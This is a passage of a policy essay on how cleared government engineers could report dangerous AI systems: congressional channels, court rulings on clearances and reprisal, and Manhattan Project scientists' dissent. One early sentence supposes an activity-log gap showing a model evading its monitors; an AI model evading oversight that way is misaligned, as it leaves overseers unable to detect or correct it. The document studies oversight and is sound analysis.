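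The first obstacle would be lack of expertise. In July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney briefed a few members of Congress on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to him the same day that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult his staff, and therefore felt unable to evaluate the program. Members of the Gang of Eight would be in much the same position if an AI warning were shown only to them, with no notes allowed. Few politicians could judge from one reading whether a gap in an activity log was a routine bug or a sign that the model was evading its monitors. An engineer can help by explaining how to reproduce the result, because a committee can ask an agency to repeat a test without settling the theory behind it.

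Members of Congress also have some power to inform the public. Under House and Senate rules, an intelligence committee can vote to release classified information. If the president objects within five days, the full chamber decides. The House committee used its rule in 2018 to release a memo on FBI surveillance, but Trump supported the release. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, which allowed Senator Mike Gravel to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing in 1971. Colleagues can still punish a member who breaks the secrecy rules, so most prefer to hint. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. A similar hint about AI might alarm people without giving outside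 researchers anything to test.

The 1998 Act sends complaints only to the two intelligence committees, so the members who oversee commercial AI or science policy might never see the NSA engineer's warning. Other committees have held public hearings with whistleblowers, but such a hearing is much easier to arrange if the president welcomes the testimony. In May 2026 James Erdman testified before the Senate homeland security committee about the origins of COVID-19, and he wrote in his statement that he wanted to support an administration order (released with a letter by Paul and Johnson, 2026).

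### Unclassified information and the MacLean case

Agencies restrict some unclassified information, and for some federal employees, whether information is classified can decide whether they may disclose it publicly. In July 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, attended a briefing about a possible hijacking plot. Soon afterwards the Transportation Security Administration cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas to save money. MacLean complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, without result, and then told a reporter. After members of Congress protested, the agency reversed the decision within a day. It later identified MacLean as the source and dismissed him in 2006 for revealing "sensitive security information", a category of unclassified information that its regulations protected.

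The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law". In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that a regulation is not a "law" in this sense. The Court reasoned that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same provision, so it must have meant something narrower by "law" alone. The Court also held that the statute directing the agency to write the regulation did not itself prohibit the disclosure, though the dissenters thought it did. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Congress or the president could still act if they considered such disclosures dangerous.

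The ruling matters for the government's AI framework, which is unclassified but unpublished. A Homeland Security employee who found that it allowed officials to skip a vital safety check might be able to give that part to a reporter and keep the Act's protection, provided that she reasonably believed it showed a substantial and specific danger and that no statute or secrecy order specifically forbade the disclosure. A company's trade secrets would be much riskier to reveal, because a criminal statute covers them. The president could remove this protection by classifying the framework. An NSA employee cannot rely on *MacLean*.

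The Court's narrow reading of "law" also weakened protection for employees. A State Department official named Rainey said he had suffered reprisal for refusing to break a federal regulation, and he relied on a rule that protected people who refused orders to break the "law". An administrative judge cited *MacLean* to reject his claim, and an appeals court agreed in 2016, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report. Congress then widened the rule to include regulations. A Homeland Security tester can now refuse an order to skip a check that a regulation requires, but the rule may not cover her if the check appears only in an informal safety plan.

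## Retaliation and the loss of a clearance

A manager can punish an engineer for a lawful warning without dismissing her, by telling the agency's security office that he doubts her trustworthiness. If the office withdraws her clearance, she can no longer read the test records or enter the test site, and the agency can then dismiss her because she cannot do her job. Nearly every post at the NSA requires a clearance, so she could not expect a transfer to unclassified work there, and other employers of cleared staff would want to know why she lost it. An engineer dismissed by an AI company can at least look for work at a competitor.

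Security offices judge people against 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign contacts, psychological conditions and the handling of protected information. The guidelines serve a real purpose, but an engineer who raises a safety concern may have given the agency a plausible ground for revoking her clearance if she once opened a file outside her compartment or befriended a foreign researcher. An investigator would then struggle to tell whether the agency acted because of that conduct or because of her warning. Historians have the same difficulty with the Atomic Energy Commission's decision to withdraw J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954.

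### Department of the Navy v. Egan

The case that shields these decisions from outside review did not involve whistleblowing. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a Navy base in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for illegally possessing a gun, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his job application, and past drinking problems. He replied that he had paid his debt to society and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. The Navy dismissed him anyway, because every job at the base required a clearance.

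Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the two sides disputed whether the board could examine the Navy's reasons. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–3 that it could not. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the president's power to control access to secrets comes mainly from his constitutional role as commander in chief and exists "quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". A clearance decision is also a prediction about what someone might do, perhaps under pressure from relatives in a hostile country, and the Court thought outsiders without security expertise could not judge how much risk was acceptable.

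The majority also pointed to the standard of proof. Agencies grant a clearance only if doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so doubts count against the employee. The board normally requires an agency to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, and applying that standard to clearance decisions would have made doubts count against the agency instead.

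The board can still check whether the agency denied the clearance, whether the job required one, whether the agency followed its procedures and whether it could have moved the employee to a nonsensitive post. The Court also said that judges hesitate to intervene in national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress could authorise more review.

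Justice Byron White objected that an employee who claimed false allegations had branded him a security risk could no longer demand a hearing. Whistleblowers soon faced this problem. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the board could not hear an employee's claim that the State Department had suspended his clearance to punish him for whistleblowing.

### How later courts have applied Egan

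Many courts have also applied *Egan* to their own review of clearance decisions. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, and he sued, alleging discrimination and punishment for protected speech. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held, in an opinion by Judge Katsas, that *Egan* barred both Lee's statutory and constitutional claims.

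The same court will hear some challenges to an agency's methods. It let employees contest security questions that they said violated their privacy and their right against self-incrimination. It also allowed a discrimination claim alleging that FBI colleagues had started a clearance inquiry by knowingly passing on false information. The second ruling may not help an engineer whose manager invents a security concern, because that employee sued under a discrimination law that lets people go to court, and the laws protecting intelligence staff from reprisal do not.

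An NSA tester would probably sue in Maryland, where the agency has its headquarters and a different appeals court sets the law. In a 2022 case about a CIA applicant, that court refused to review a psychological evaluation even though the CIA said it was not a formal clearance denial. According to the National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*, the judges focused on the evaluation's function, which was to assess whether the applicant could protect secrets.

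Federal courts covering Florida, Georgia and Alabama will not review even the early stages of a security clearance inquiry. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026) reprints part of a June ruling in the case of Kelli-Ann Reilly, an FBI financial analyst for 26 years. She says the bureau suspended her clearance within a month of her telling a supervisor that the 2020 election involved irregularities. Judge Kyle Dudek called her allegations "profoundly troubling" but ruled that he had no jurisdiction.

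### The rules against reprisal

Congress and President Obama responded to these gaps with several overlapping rules, which protect different people and rarely lead to a courtroom.

| Rule | Who it covers | Who investigates | Remedy | Can a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most civilian employees outside the intelligence agencies | Office of Special Counsel | The Merit Systems Protection Board can order reinstatement, back pay and damages | Yes, on appeal, but not for the loss of a clearance |
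| Presidential Policy Directive 19 | Intelligence staff for most job actions, and anyone with a clearance for actions against it | Agency inspector general, then a panel of three inspectors general | Recommendations to the agency head | No |
| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Intelligence employees and contractors | Normally an inspector general, under procedures the president sets | Correction of the reprisal, including reinstatement | No |
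| 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | Employees and contractors with clearances | The agency, then an appeal to the director of national intelligence | Restored position, back pay and damages | No |
| Contractor statutes, 41 U.S.C. 4712 and 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Contractors' employees outside intelligence work | Agency inspector general | The agency can order the contractor to reinstate and compensate the employee | Yes, with a jury |

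Presidential Policy Directive 19, which Obama signed in October 2012, forbids agencies to punish intelligence staff for protected disclosures or to take away anyone's clearance for making one. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a guide on the federal inspectors general's website, explains that the clearance rule covers contractors' employees but does not protect disclosures to the press. An employee who loses her case before her agency's inspector general can ask an outside panel to review it. If the panel agrees with her, the agency head must carefully consider its recommendation but may reject it. The directive gives her no right she can enforce in court, and a president could withdraw it.

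Congress put similar protections into statute in 2014. Section 3234 bans reprisals such as demotion or dismissal in the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Congress added contractors in 2018, and the Government Accountability Project says it helped secure that change for hundreds of thousands of people. The section leaves enforcement to the president, which is a problem if the reprisal began in the White House.

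Under section 3341(j), an employee who believes she lost her clearance in retaliation for a disclosure has 90 days to appeal inside her agency and can then go to the director of national intelligence. She must show that her disclosure contributed to the decision, and the agency can answer that it would have acted the same way without it. Congress originally required officials weighing that answer to give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat, and it capped damages at $300,000. The section also rules out judicial review.

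A tester cannot appeal a suspension of her clearance that the agency imposes for an investigation and ends within a year, and the agency head can extend that period by certifying that an extension is needed. If an agency suspended her clearance after she warned about a coming deployment, she could remain without access until long after the model was in use.

The contractor statutes are much stronger. If the agency denies relief, or does not decide within 210 days, the employee can sue her employer and have a jury hear the case. But both laws exclude disclosures that relate to an intelligence agency's activity or that the employee discovered while working for one. A contractor's engineer who reports a fault in a model that handles army supply records could get a jury trial, but not if her company moved her to an NSA contract and she reported the same fault there. Even on the army contract,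 she would have trouble if the government revoked her clearance before the company dismissed her. The company could say that it dismissed her because she no longer had a clearance, and under *Egan* the jury could not review the government's reasons for revoking it.

Since December 2022, Congress has let FBI employees who report reprisal take their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board if the Justice Department rejects them or takes too long. Because the FBI handles many secrets, this weakens the argument that an outside tribunal cannot safely hear intelligence employees' cases. The board still may not judge the merits of a clearance decision.

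### How often complaints succeed

No agency appears to publish a complete count of reprisal complaints and outcomes for cleared staff. The older figures that exist show few employees winning. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 62 FBI retaliation complaints that the Justice Department had closed over five years. The department had ruled for the employee in three, and the slowest case took 10.6 years. In 2018 The Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review of 190 reprisal cases at six intelligence agencies. Only one had ended in the whistleblower's favour, after 742 days.

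Neither count shows how many complaints deserved to succeed. Some employees who face discipline for good reasons claim reprisal, and investigators should reject those claims. The FBI cases predate the new right of appeal. The review of the intelligence agencies was never made public, so outsiders cannot check how the reviewers chose or classified cases. Still, one success in 190 is hard to explain by weak complaints alone, because each agency was investigating its own managers.

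In 2016, Directive 19's outside panel found that George Ellard, then the NSA's inspector general, had retaliated against an NSA employee. The agency's director proposed to dismiss Ellard, who contested the finding. In 2014, Ellard had said publicly that Edward Snowden could have brought his concerns to him. Ellard's case gives an NSA tester a reason to take her complaint to one of the other two inspectors general open to her.

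In May 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general warned that FBI employees whose clearances had been suspended for more than a year still had no proper way to claim reprisal, despite the 2014 statute. Marcus Allen, an FBI employee, lost his access in early 2022 after he sent colleagues material that questioned the bureau's account of the attack on the Capitol. The FBI restored his clearance in 2024 and gave him 27 months' back pay, but few engineers could go that long without a salary.

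### Clearances revoked by presidential order

In 2025 President Trump began revoking clearances himself. On his first day back in office he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of John Bolton, his former adviser, and 49 former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. He accused the signers of misusing their authority to influence an election. Presidents had restricted individuals' access before, but not on this scale. Joe Biden, for example, ended Trump's intelligence briefings in 2021.

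*Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (Cappelletti, 2025), an Associated Press article, reports that a memorandum of 22 March 2025 targeted the security clearances of the lawyer Mark Zaid and 14 other people. *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (ACLU of the District of Columbia, 2026) lists Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Joe Biden among them. Orders against law firms that Trump disliked also suspended their employees' clearances.

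In August 2025 Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, also revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicising or leaking intelligence. Press reports identified one as Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the NSA who worked on AI. There is no public evidence that he lost his clearance for raising a safety concern, but his case shows that technical seniority and expertise the agency needs may not protect an AI specialist from a decision made above the agency.

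### The Zaid case

Zaid, who represents whistleblowers, had held a clearance for more than two decades. He represented the employee who filed the 2019 Ukraine complaint, and Trump afterward called Zaid a "sleazeball" and suggested suing him for treason. In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the Capitol attack, and four days later a news report said that Trump planned to revoke his clearance.

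In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia provisionally set aside, on 23 December 2025, the revocation of Zaid's clearance. Judge Amir Ali found that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the "sole reason" for the revocation. The government admitted that agencies had given him none of the usual process, which includes written notice, a chance to respond, permission to have a lawyer, and an appeal. Some Defense Department procedures also include a hearing before the final decision.

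That admission allowed Ali to review the case despite *Egan*. Nobody had made the individual prediction that *Egan* protects from review, so he could consider whether skipping the assessment was lawful. He also noted that the memorandum referred to the "national interest" but never mentioned national security. He concluded that Zaid was likely to prove violations of free speech, due process and his clients' right to a lawyer of their choice.

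The loss had already affected whistleblowers. Zaid turned down new clients, and officials denied him access to a complaint he had helped a client file. Whenever a cleared lawyer loses access, intelligence employees have fewer people to consult.

The injunction does not prevent agencies from revoking Zaid's clearance again for independent reasons through their ordinary procedure. *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government agreed to obey the injunction while appealing but left open the possibility of such a revocation.

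On appeal, the government relies on the president's constitutional control of secrets. The Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026) summarises its brief: the president decides whom he can trust, nobody is entitled to a clearance, and courts have no standards for judging his prediction about whether someone is trustworthy, even if that person calls the dispute constitutional. The practical argument for this is that the president answers to voters if a secret leaks, whereas a judge who orders the government to keep trusting someone does not. The government also told Ali that procedures written by earlier presidents cannot bind the current one. Ali answered that the memorandum had told agencies to act "consistent with existing law", which included those procedures. A president who drafted his order more carefully could avoid that answer,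 though he would still face the constitutional claims.

Zaid's side replies that the power to decide on clearances does not extend to using it for a forbidden purpose. His lawyer warned the appeals court against giving the president a "blank check", according to Law&Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'*. Paul Clement, arguing for four law firms in the same set of appeals, told the judges that the government had consistently decided clearances individually since the Second World War. The Texas Lawbook reports that he gave the example of a firm where the staff with suspended clearances included people about to serve as military reserve officers. Those suspensions are hard to defend as predictions about individuals, because the orders covered whole firms.

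The critics have the better argument when an agency revokes a clearance with no assessment at all. Their argument is less useful to an engineer whose agency sends her a proper notice, hears her reply and then rules against her for a hidden reason, because *Egan* protects that kind of decision. Congress could change this. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* quotes the appeals court in the Lee case as saying that Congress had "attempted neither to restrict, nor to make judicially reviewable" clearance decisions. The claim that Congress had not tried to restrict them is hard to reconcile with section 3341(j), which plainly forbids retaliatory revocations, but that section also prevents people from enforcing it in court.

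An engineer would also have a weaker free-speech claim than Zaid. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. For a tester, those duties usually include reporting a dangerous result to her supervisor.

The appeals court heard the case on 14 May 2026. Its three judges pressed the government on the difference between national security and national interest (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*). On 19 November, Clement was still discussing a possible divided ruling and a Supreme Court appeal in the law firms' cases (Simson 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

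### Changes in civil-service status

An agency can also weaken a dissenter's position by changing the legal category of her job. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover posts that the government has excepted from ordinary civil-service rules because of their confidential or policy-making character. Until recently, this exclusion mostly applied to political appointees. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued a final rule creating a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career staff who influence policy. The office expected about 50,000 posts to move into the new category.

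People in those posts can no longer appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The rule still forbids retaliation against them, but their own agency, rather than the Office of Special Counsel, is responsible for enforcing the ban. The administration argues that presidents need to be able to remove officials who obstruct their policies. An elected president has a fair claim to that power, but a department's leaders may see an official who reports its unsafe AI system as obstructive.

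A post changes category only when the president moves it. A Treasury engineer who runs tests and writes up the results should be hard to describe as a policy-maker. The post of a colleague who drafts the department's rules for deploying AI models would be much easier to move, and she may be best placed to notice that nobody is following those rules.

NSA staff depend less on that rule, since the Act never covered them. They depend more on whether courts will make intelligence agencies follow their own procedures. In July 2026, a divided panel of the appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia upheld an order letting intelligence officers appeal their dismissals internally at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the agencies had dismissed them over assignments involving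 diversity and accessibility. An NSA engineer could cite the ruling if her agency dismissed her without an appeal that its regulations promised. The government has asked the full court to review the ruling, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

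## How nuclear weapons scientists dissented under secrecy

No cleared employee appears to have tested these rules by publicly warning about a dangerous AI system. The nearest precedents come from nuclear weapons scientists, who understood a new danger before the public knew it existed. Over seventy years they tried most of the ways to object under secrecy, from private argument to resignation. For much of that time there were few whistleblower laws, but the Espionage Act was in force, and the government could always withdraw a scientist's access.

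### Arguments inside the Manhattan Project

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had better access to leaders than any of the scientists who followed him. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. According to CERN Courier, Churchill angrily rejected the idea, and that September the two leaders signed a note turning it down. The note also called for inquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. When Albert Einstein suggested that he and Bohr contact leading scientists abroad, Bohr thought they should obey the wartime security rules.

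The next attempt came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had developed the method for producing plutonium. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that doubts surfaced there because the laboratory had finished its main task, so its scientists had more time to think than their colleagues at Los Alamos, who were still building the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, chaired a committee of seven that finished its report on 11 June 1945. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote *The Franck Report* because they knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind did not know about, though they claimed no authority on national policy.

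The Franck Report argued that the American lead would not last. Scientists abroad already knew the basic physics, and Franck's committee expected other countries to catch up in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.) The committee concluded that secrecy could not protect American cities for long and that only an international agreement could. Other governments would hardly trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and then dropped it without warning. The committee proposed showing the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. If officials thought an agreement was hopeless, the committee argued, they had even more reason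 to wait, because the first explosion would start the arms race and delay would lengthen the American lead.

Franck took the report to Washington to give to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, shows that Compton also misdescribed the report as a call to outlaw the weapon in war, leaving out the conditions under which the committee would have accepted its use. Stimson's adviser George Harrison repeated the error in a memo to Stimson two weeks later. It is unclear whether Stimson ever read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted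 it, remembered feeling that the scientists were surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall" (Nuclear Museum).

Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had a Scientific Panel of Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. In its reply of 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel acknowledged that its colleagues disagreed, but could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and asking for their suggestions about cooperation. It added that scientists had no special competence to solve the political and military problems the bomb raised.

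The panel may have been right that a demonstration would fail. The United States had very few bombs, and a dud in front of Japanese observers could have encouraged Japan to fight on. But the Interim Committee had already recommended on 1 June, ten days before Franck's group finished, that the military use the bomb without warning. On 21 June it accepted the panel's conclusion about military use, according to a history on the website of the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). Even the official advisers had little effect where their advice departed from the existing plan. The committee did not take up the panel's idea of asking other powers for suggestions, and only advised President Harry Truman to mention to the Soviets that a new weapon was coming.

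Military censors later inked out parts of every copy of the Franck Report. They replaced the committee's statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" with a phrase about considerations of tactics. They also blacked out a sentence after the passage explaining that the scientists had built the bomb out of fear of Germany. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog Restricted Data that the Army required eight changes before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Chicago scientists, could print the report in 1946.

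### The Chicago poll

In July 1945 Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the laboratory day to day, to find out what its scientists thought. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) describes how he gave the questions to eight section chiefs in person, on sheets marked "Secret", and collected every copy afterwards to be destroyed. About two thirds of the academic staff he polled put a number from one to five in an envelope.

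| What the government should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
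| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Each side could cite the result as support. The first three options, with 87% of the votes, all allowed full use eventually, but the second and third, with 72%, required a demonstration and a new offer of surrender first. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who reported to the project's head, General Leslie Groves, combined the first two options and counted 61% in favour of using the bomb in a military setting.

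Much of the confusion came from the phrase "military demonstration", which nobody defined. Some voters may have imagined a strike on an isolated base. Kirstein notes that officials often used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing all kinds of targets. When asked for his own view on 23 July, Compton voted "with the majority" and said the United States should use the bomb, though no more drastically than needed to bring surrender (JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). Two weeks later, the government dropped the first bomb on the centre of a city, with no demonstration and no specific warning. Few of the 69 people who chose the second option can have meant to endorse that. The poll gave managers an accurate count of opinion, but the people who wrote the question and reported the answers also supported the existing plan, and voters could not publicly correct how those people interpreted the results.

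### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist on Franck's committee, had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and drafted the letter with which Einstein alerted Roosevelt to the bomb in 1939. He tried to reach the new president, Truman, directly. The first draft of his petition, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), dated 3 July, called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed it, and Szilard then rewrote it to win wider support.

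The final version of Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, carried 70 signatures, including his own. It dropped the draft's phrase about annihilating cities and asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the government had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Kirstein points out that neither version proposed a demonstration or a warning about the new weapon, and he reads both as conditional objections rather than rejections of the bomb. The final text is plainly conditional. The draft also mentioned surrender terms, but its closing request contained no condition, so Compton had some reason to treat it as an outright rejection.

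Szilard did not expect to change the decision, but his *cover letter, July 4, 1945* told colleagues that scientists should go on record however small their chance of influence. Germans who kept silent about their government's crimes would have risked life and liberty by protesting, he wrote, while the project's scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure. He underestimated their risk. That same day, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had discussed with him in 1943. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (Dannen, 1995) argues that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had mentioned secrets to Cherwell. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

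The petition met resistance at the project's other sites. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it. The Nuclear Museum reports that the Army stopped its circulation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project produced uranium and plutonium. Staff there signed their own versions. Eighteen asked for "convincing warnings" before any attack, and at least 67 asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon first. Two others at Oak Ridge wrote a counterpetition accusing Szilard of exposing the project's secrets. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest counted about 152 signatures on the petitions that questioned unrestricted use. He had signed one at Oak Ridge and later searched the National Archives to find out what happened to it.

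Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels, and on 19 July he gave it to Compton. He sealed the signed copy in an envelope addressed to the president and asked that only people authorised to open the president's mail see the names. Compton sent the petitions to Nichols on 24 July. Nichols sent them to Groves the next day, and Groves kept them until 1 August, when he delivered them to Stimson's office. On 25 July, the day the papers reached Groves, the Army issued the order to drop the bomb as soon as weather permitted after about 3 August.

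Nichols had recommended passing the petitions to Truman "with the proper comments", because he thought this would help to control scientists with political ideas and keep them to proper channels. Harrison put them in a secret file instead. Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained in a memorandum of May 1946 that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been heard through the Scientific Panel, and that sending the papers on would serve "no useful purpose", particularly as the president was abroad. Truman was at the Potsdam conference in Germany or travelling from 6 July to 7 August. He later told an aide that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough, so the petition would probably not have changed his mind. Gest did not expect it to, but still thought officials were wrong to keep it from him.

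After the bombing of Hiroshima, Szilard told the Army that he meant to publish the petition. Groves's office asked him to treat it as Secret. Szilard refused to do so based only on a phone call and asked for the reasons in writing. He received a three-page letter, also stamped Secret, in which an officer guessed that Groves was concerned readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project, which might have slowed the work. The Army did not declassify the petition until 1958, so readers of Compton's 1956 memoir, which described the drafts, had no official text to compare with his account.

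Clerks drew up lists of the petition's signers that labelled each one "important" or "not important" and recorded when some of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' contents with the petition, infers that officials meant to retaliate. Kirstein calls the lists intrusive but finds no evidence of a purge. The Nuclear Museum says many signers later had trouble obtaining clearances. The lists would have given signers good reason to worry about reprisal, though they don't prove that it happened.

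### Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 because he feared a German bomb. That March, at dinner, he heard Groves say that the weapon's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in the year he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to leave. Historians generally regard him as the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

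When James Chadwick, the head of the British team, passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying. The file claimed that Rotblat planned to fly back to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. The invented details were easy to disprove, but Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe. He recalled in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that the meeting had a harmless purpose and that Chadwick had given permission. The violation still made him vulnerable once he had decided to leave.

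The security chief dropped the accusation but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was true but was not the reason. Kirstein adds that officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he discussed his views on the bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. A box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he never recovered it.

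His resignation therefore had no effect on the project. A colleague at Los Alamos with the same doubts could not have learned that a respected physicist had acted on them. He first gave his reasons publicly in the 1985 *Bulletin* article. By then he had spent decades organising the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

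### Campaigning once the secret was out

The scientists had the most influence after August 1945, when the bomb's existence was no longer secret. The government published an official account of the physics that month, so the scientists could argue about policy without revealing anything new. Nichols warned Szilard in writing that the Espionage Act still applied and that careless talk would endanger the country.

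In October the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to hold the top posts in a new atomic energy agency and set harsh penalties for breaching secrecy. A House committee planned to finish its hearings in one day. Oppenheimer and other senior advisers supported the bill, but younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to lobby members of Congress and spoke to newspapers and civic groups. They soon formed the organisation that became the Federation of American Scientists. In December Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalising information had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because scientists could not combine what they knew.

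The May-Johnson bill stalled, and the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control of atomic energy to a commission of five civilians. The campaigners' victory was incomplete. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had alarmed Congress, and the Act also created a category of information called Restricted Data, with severe punishments for disclosing it. The campaign worked partly because it concerned a bill in Congress, so scientists could testify and voters could write to their representatives. The military controlled the technical secrets throughout the campaign.

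In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought it immoral and wrote an article against it for the April issue of *Scientific American*. The Atomic Energy Commission ordered the magazine to stop printing and cut several technical passages, and it had the 3,000 copies already printed burned. The magazine's publisher, Gerard Piel, protested that the physics was already public. The commission worried partly because a statement by someone with Bethe's access could confirm what others could only guess.

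The edited issue still included Bethe's moral argument, but the censorship left readers less able to judge whether he was right. Bethe later worked on the hydrogen bomb himself, after a new design in 1951 made it look feasible and he concluded that the Soviets could build one too.

### Official advice and the Oppenheimer hearing

Before Truman made his announcement, the government sought advice from the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. The committee met in October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test. All eight members present opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and six said the country should never build it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested asking other nations to join in a pledge not to develop it.

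The members of the General Advisory Committee who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were legitimate dissenters, with clearances, the right to see the evidence and a legal duty to advise. Most of the Atomic Energy Commission agreed with them, but the military, leading members of Congress and physicists such as Teller wanted the weapon. Truman approved work on it on 31 January 1950 after asking whether the Russians could build one. The public knew little about the committee's reasons because its report was secret.

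Oppenheimer was later punished partly for his advice, though historians disagree about how large a part it played. In December 1953 the commission suspended his clearance. Nichols, the colonel who had forwarded Szilard's petition, was by then the commission's general manager and sent the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist associates before the war and a false story he had told security officers in 1943, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The hearing in April and May 1954 was unfair. The commission's lawyer used classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI had recorded Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

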